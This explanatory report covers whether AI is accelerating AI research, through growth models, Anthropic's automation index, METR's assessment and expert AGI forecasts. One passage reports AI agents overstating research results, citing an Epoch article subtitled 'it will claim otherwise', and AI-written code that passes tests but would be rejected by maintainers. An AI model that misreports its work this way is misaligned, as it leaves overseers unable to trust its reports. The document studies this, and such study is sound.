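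Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the same amount of research effort produces less and less progress. Research productivity in the US economy as a whole halves about every 13 years. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

When people do the research, S can grow only as fast as companies hire. Suppose AI does all of it, on a fixed number of chips. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so S doubles whenever A does. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the process sustains itself if λ is at least β. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take if the first took a year.

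| λ − β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| −0.2 | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, which can't happen. Genewein and colleagues note that frictions in finite systems usually turn such hyperbolic growth into an S-shaped curve long before that point, but nobody knows when those frictions would start to slow AI research.

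A field's history gives a rough estimate of λ/β. When progress is steady, rising effort just offsets rising difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of S. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%, so the ratio was about 5. For the whole economy, the figures from Bloom's team imply a ratio of about a third. By this measure, a self-sustaining process would have been possible in chips but not in the economy at large, even though people often cite the team's paper as evidence that research runs into diminishing returns.

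Whether AI progress would speed up or slow down depends on what counts as research effort. Ho's 2024 study found that the algorithmic efficiency of language models improved about threefold a year. If effort means staff, and staff doubled each year, the ratio of the growth rates is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6, and progress would speed up. If effort means computing power for experiments, and that grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's total compute spending recently has, the ratio is log 3 / log 4, or about 0.8, and progress would slow down. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a fuller model of this feedback in a July 2026 post in METR's *Notes*.

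### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its research and development is done by AI. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, the company divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task, such as designing an experiment or repairing a broken training run. Every month it rates each kind on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request and a person approves the result. Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026, 12% in May and 26% in August. By August, AI was at least an equal collaborator in over 90% of the work, but none of it was fully automated.

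These figures are self-reported, and Claude helped to produce the ratings. Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff, and they matched exactly 59% of the time and differed by at most one level 97% of the time. Two staff members who rated the same task matched exactly only 35% of the time. Claude's ratings are no more erratic than people's, but the boundaries between levels are unclear, and a small change in how raters apply them could change the 26% figure substantially. The rise since March is too large for such a change to explain all of it.

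OpenAI uses a milestone instead of an index. In September 2026, it announced in the post *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

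Neither measure shows how much faster research has become. A lab could hand a quarter of its work to AI and gain little if its researchers then spent their time checking the results. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The company's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures lines of code and not their quality.

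METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that the eightfold figure is still informative. He says that if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. The result depends on how much coding matters to research. Suppose output is code^s × other work^(1−s), where s reflects how much coding matters. If s is a third and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a gap between coding activity and software releases that fits an s of about 0.25, which would make the gain at Anthropic about 1.7-fold.

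### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, conducted about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

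The estimate is based largely on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. The scores of Anthropic's models, including internal ones, rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 a year since. This is a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR found only a 1.4-fold acceleration when it included models from all developers. This lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic trailed its rivals in 2025 and has since caught up, because catching up is easier than leading. It may be too low if the rivals' earlier models were better tuned to the benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 on Epoch's public index, compared with 162.5 for Fable 5 in June. That is about 28 points a year, close to METR's figure for Anthropic, but Epoch changed its statistical method in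 between, so the match may be a coincidence.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, AI alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The 80% figure is a judgement by people who saw the internal data, not a measurement.

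Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regards these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and an individual's speedup does not equal the company's. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's reliance on a small staff survey. METR's own survey of 349 technical workers found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, according to its *Featured Research*, but METR doubts the real gain was that large.

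Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. On a straightforward reading, the claim means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely. An employee who finishes a programming task in a twelfth of the time could easily report a twelvefold gain without meeting this standard.

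Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to appear fast. But its own August report said AI had made research significantly faster without yet doubling its speed (Benzinga, 2026), and METR concluded that the report understated the acceleration (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). This makes deliberate exaggeration by the company less likely.

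A doubled pace is not yet evidence of a self-sustaining process. In the growth model, a useful new tool raises a company's S once. Progress speeds up, then gradually slows again as ideas get harder to find, unless S keeps rising. In a self-sustaining process, each improvement would raise S further. Both accounts fit the data so far. According to Globaia, 2027 would bring roughly two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate if the present pace continued, but four to five years' worth in the AI Futures Project's model, which includes feedback. Another year of data would help distinguish the two accounts.

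### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers, human or artificial, test most of their ideas by training models, and for this they need chips. One can include chips in the growth model by writing research effort as:

S = L^a × C^(1−a)

L is labour by people or AI, C is the computing power available for experiments, and a is the weight of labour. If C is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research effort by only 2^a, so research sustains itself only if a × λ is at least as large as β. If efficiency tripled each year in the past while staff doubled and computing power quadrupled, a would have to be at least about 0.77 for research to sustain itself.

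If accurate, the Slack polls would be evidence against rapid self-improvement. If twelve times as much labour only doubled the pace of progress, and λ is 1, then a is about 0.28, because 12^0.28 is about 2. At that value, computing power would be by far the more important input, and adding AI researchers without adding chips would bring sharply diminishing returns. If employees greatly exaggerated their gains, a could be much higher.

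Better algorithms may loosen this limit. A method that halves the compute needed to train a model also lets researchers run twice as many experiments on the same chips, so C effectively grows along with A. This works as long as small experiments are informative. Ideas like the transformer, whose advantage grew with compute, may need tests near the scale of the newest models, and a company can run only a few of those, even if older models come to need much less compute to train.

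AI can also make experiments run faster. In a recurring test at Anthropic, each new model tries to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, which notes that Anthropic's figures are unaudited. A company's real training code is probably much better optimised than the test code, so this result does not mean that a company could run 52 times as many experiments on its chips.

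METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

If chips are the scarce input, good judgement about which experiments to run becomes more valuable. Suppose a company has enough chips for 20 large experiments a month, and one idea in 20 works. A thousand agents that write code instantly would still produce only one success a month, because the chips limit the number of experiments. An agent that chose ideas well enough that one in five worked would produce four.

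### Experiments, questions and concepts

So far AI does much more to run experiments than to choose them. In June 2026 researchers at Epoch AI divided the work at leading AI companies into 62 tasks and rated how much of each AI typically does. By their best guess, which Globaia summarises, AI already leads in writing and reviewing code, generating training data and launching training runs, but only helps people think when they choose what to work on, divide up computing power and decide what to release. In describing its research intern, OpenAI similarly says that "people still set our research priorities".

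In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can do more than the engineering. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Two papers are a very small sample, better models have appeared since, and researchers may be too critical of other people's answers to their own questions. Still, the agents failed even though people had already chosen the questions for them.

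Work can pass an automatic check and still not satisfy an expert. METR found in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Research often has no automatic test. An October 2026 Epoch AI article by David Owen and Lynette Bye on whether AI can automate AI research is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". If agents overstate their results, a company running thousands of them needs people to check the claims, and those people become another limit on S.

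There is even less evidence that AI can form new concepts of the kind Sutskever and Deutsch think are missing. METR's interviews suggest that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Models have proved new results in mathematics, but people chose most of the problems. Anthropic's index records who does the work, not whether it contains a new idea, and METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. Both could keep rising even if companies only improved existing methods.

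People who think AI needs only engineering can reasonably answer that the transformer and reasoning models both came from combining and testing known parts, and that AI is becoming good at this. If the missing ideas are also combinations of known parts, agents might find them by running many competent experiments, without anything Deutsch would call creativity.

Even then, a company could improve its odds of finding a missing idea soon, but could not guarantee a date. Suppose that at today's level of effort, the idea would take 20 years to find on average, with the same chance of success each year. Ten times the effort would cut the average to two years if λ is 1, or to a little over six if researchers often duplicate each other's work and λ is 0.5. With an average of two years, there is still an 8% chance that the search takes more than five. These figures also assume that the models can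 find the idea at all. If today's models never make the right sort of guess, running more copies will not help, and someone would first have to find out how to build a model that does.

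## Surveys and forecasts of experts

How much new science AI still needs is partly a matter of judgement, so several organisations have surveyed people who know the field. Most respondents doubt that larger versions of current systems will be enough for AGI, and they disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Experts have recently tended to underestimate AI on questions whose answers are now known.

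### Whether current methods are enough

The most quoted figure is the 76% of respondents who said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed people in its community and published the result in a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025).

The survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds worked mainly at universities, 19% did research for companies, and roughly a fifth were students. They could choose which of the report's topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning, for example, and 31% chose robots and other systems that act in a physical environment. The 76% may therefore be a share of far fewer than 475 people, and those who chose the AGI questions may hold different views from the rest.

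AAAI prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as the first reasoning models appeared. Many people then would have taken "current approaches" to mean mainly larger models trained on more text. The phrase now also covers large-scale reinforcement learning, long written reasoning and software that saves a model's notes during a long task. A researcher who answered "unlikely" in early 2025 could therefore answer differently today without changing her mind about the older method.

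The question also does not separate the two sides of the dispute, because someone who expects AGI to come from a series of ordinary improvements, such as better memory, could call scaling alone "unlikely" to work and still believe that only engineering remains.

Among respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules, would have to make up at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning. A share of at least half now looks too high for mathematics, where language models trained with reinforcement learning have solved research-level problems. But these models often use programs and proof checkers, which are symbolic methods.

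In a newer online survey, run from 1 to 9 October 2026, the computer security news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers directly whether AGI needs a breakthrough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité* reports that 69.6% thought a breakthrough was necessary for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts.

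This survey had so few respondents that the 52.4% could be off by about 10 points either way through chance alone, so it doesn't establish that a majority of researchers hold that view. It also doesn't show that scepticism has fallen since the AAAI survey, because Cybernews asked different people a different question.

Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. By that definition, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. These three groups make up 68 of the 103 respondents. Since 54 respondents said AGI needed a breakthrough, at least 19 of the 68 must have said so too. They presumably expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened, so people who say AGI needs new science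 don't necessarily expect a long wait.

### When researchers expect AGI

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when they expect advances in AI. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, before most of the test results described earlier. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses. These researchers gave an even chance that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which the survey calls "high-level machine intelligence".

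The date by which experts give machines an even chance of being able to do every task has moved closer, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. But when AI Impacts asked about every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. The two dates should be almost the same, because a machine that can do every task can also do every job. AI Impacts doesn't know why they differ so much, though it thinks the definitions and wording contribute. Perhaps respondents think of benchmarks when asked about tasks, but of surgeons and plumbers when asked about occupations. Whatever the cause, the gap is a reason not to put much weight on the exact year.

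The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is not new. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reports a 50% chance that machines will outperform humans at every task by 2047 and a 50% chance that every occupation will be fully automatable by 2116.

Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited to its latest survey replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who know most about unreleased models, are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from.

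The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also includes "superforecasters", who have made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives their answers from April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI has two parts:

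- A commercially available system can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running the system costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

FRI asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panellists would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. If this happens before 2100, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

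| Group | Answers from | Event | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |
| FRI experts | April to May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| FRI superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |

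FRI's dates assume that AGI will arrive, so they are earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. The median forecasts are an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes at all, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. Multiplying these gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The same calculation gives 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

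FRI also asked what panellists will agree on, which may differ from what will be true. An expert might expect AGI in 2045 but think her colleagues will take another five years to acknowledge it. The forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises FRI for asking such questions. One reply points out that researchers often ask people what others think because it can produce more honest answers.

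Both organisations include cost in their definitions, so their dates depend on cost as well as on whether known methods lead to general ability. A system that did every job but cost ten times as much as a person would meet neither definition. But FRI's cost limit is high enough that a system could meet its definition of AGI and still be far from a cheap utility.

The experts also disagreed a lot, which the median doesn't show. In the panel's first results, differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The vast majority of the forecasts still fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about.

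### Estimates from people who run laboratories

Buntz reports that in April 2026 Greg Brockman put OpenAI's progress towards AGI at "70 to 80%". According to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he had described the debate over how far text models can go as "definitively answered", because they were "going to go to AGI". OpenAI had also given up video generation, partly because of this belief, so the company probably holds it sincerely, though it may still be wrong.

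The percentage is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, because Brockman did not say what it measures. Suppose reaching AGI takes ten equal steps and, roughly as in Altman's first observation, each step takes ten times the resources of the one before. A company that had completed eight steps would be 80% of the way there but would have used only 1% of the resources it needed. If one of the last steps required an unknown idea, even knowing the company's budget would not be enough to predict when it would finish.

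Demis Hassabis was much more cautious at Davos in January 2026, where he called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). In interviews around that time, he suggested that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. That would put him among those who think AI progress needs new science. His remarks predate the high scores on ARC-AGI-3 and OpenAI's largest mathematical claims, and he may have revised his estimate since.

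Company leaders have a financial reason to predict early success. Amodei has said AGI "could come as early as 2026", and in February 2025 Altman wrote that systems pointing to it were "coming into view". Fortune (2025) noted that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, and that many academics regard them as marketing. Hassabis's caution shows that running a laboratory doesn't determine a person's opinion. However, he may have less need to attract investors, because Google can fund research from its advertising income, while OpenAI and Anthropic have depended heavily on outside investment.

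Sceptics have interests too. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI report as the society's president, is a senior researcher at IBM. In Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, an article published by IBM, she argues for combining neural networks with explicit reasoning, and IBM has a research project on this. Sutskever, Sutton and Chollet have founded organisations that will look like better investments if current methods fall short. University researchers have far less computing power than companies, so they would have less to contribute if scaling were enough. These interests don't make the sceptics wrong, but they do mean that the sceptics are not neutral judges of the companies' claims.

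### How earlier forecasts turned out

Checking old forecasts avoids some of these problems, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters that included a question on when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI did so in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts in the field 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

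Later forecasts have also been too low. In the spring of 2026, FRI asked its panel how long METR's time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey began was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos, so most of the predicted increase had already happened with more than seven months of the year left.

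The median expert on the same panel gave an even chance that by 2030 a model would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Both forecasts may already be too conservative. The tasks GPT-5 could complete half the time were about 5.5 times as long as those it could complete 80% of the time. If the newest models can finish 40-hour tasks half the time, and that ratio still holds, they can finish tasks of about seven hours 80% of the time.

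Experts also underestimated progress in programming contests. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, they expected the best model to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test made from contest problems. A model reached 33% on an earlier set of the test's problems, but the comparison is inexact because the two sets may differ in difficulty.

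These misses are correlated. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament stopped updating their answers a month before ChatGPT came out and nearly two years before the first reasoning model, so one unexpected advance could have made many of their forecasts about mathematics and programming wrong at once. The misses still support higher expectations for the near future, but less strongly than the same number of independent misses would.

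Other forecasts predicted progress much too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. In the first AI Impacts survey, the median researcher expected that in about six years, by 2022, robots would fold laundry as well and as quickly as a shop worker, but in 2022 they still could not. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, that may have been close to true for some teams at Anthropic, but it was not true of the software industry.

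Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, helped write *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January 2026. Kokotajlo and two colleagues published different dates in April, so 2034 is not a settled estimate, and it is too early to call the original forecast wrong.

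80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, found that all five kinds of forecaster it looked at had moved their estimated dates for AGI earlier in recent years. A group that made full use of the evidence should move its dates later about as often as earlier, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that forecasters have been reacting too slowly. However, AI Impacts surveys different people each time, which may explain part of the change in its dates.

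Experts have recently underestimated AI progress mostly in mathematics and programming, where a program or an expert can check the answer. They have overestimated progress in physical work and whole occupations, and how quickly industries change. FRI's definition of AGI excludes physical work but covers every office profession, including jobs where nobody can quickly tell whether the work was good. Experts' mistakes about mathematics are therefore a reason to move the 2050 date earlier, but by fewer years than their Olympiad forecasts were off.
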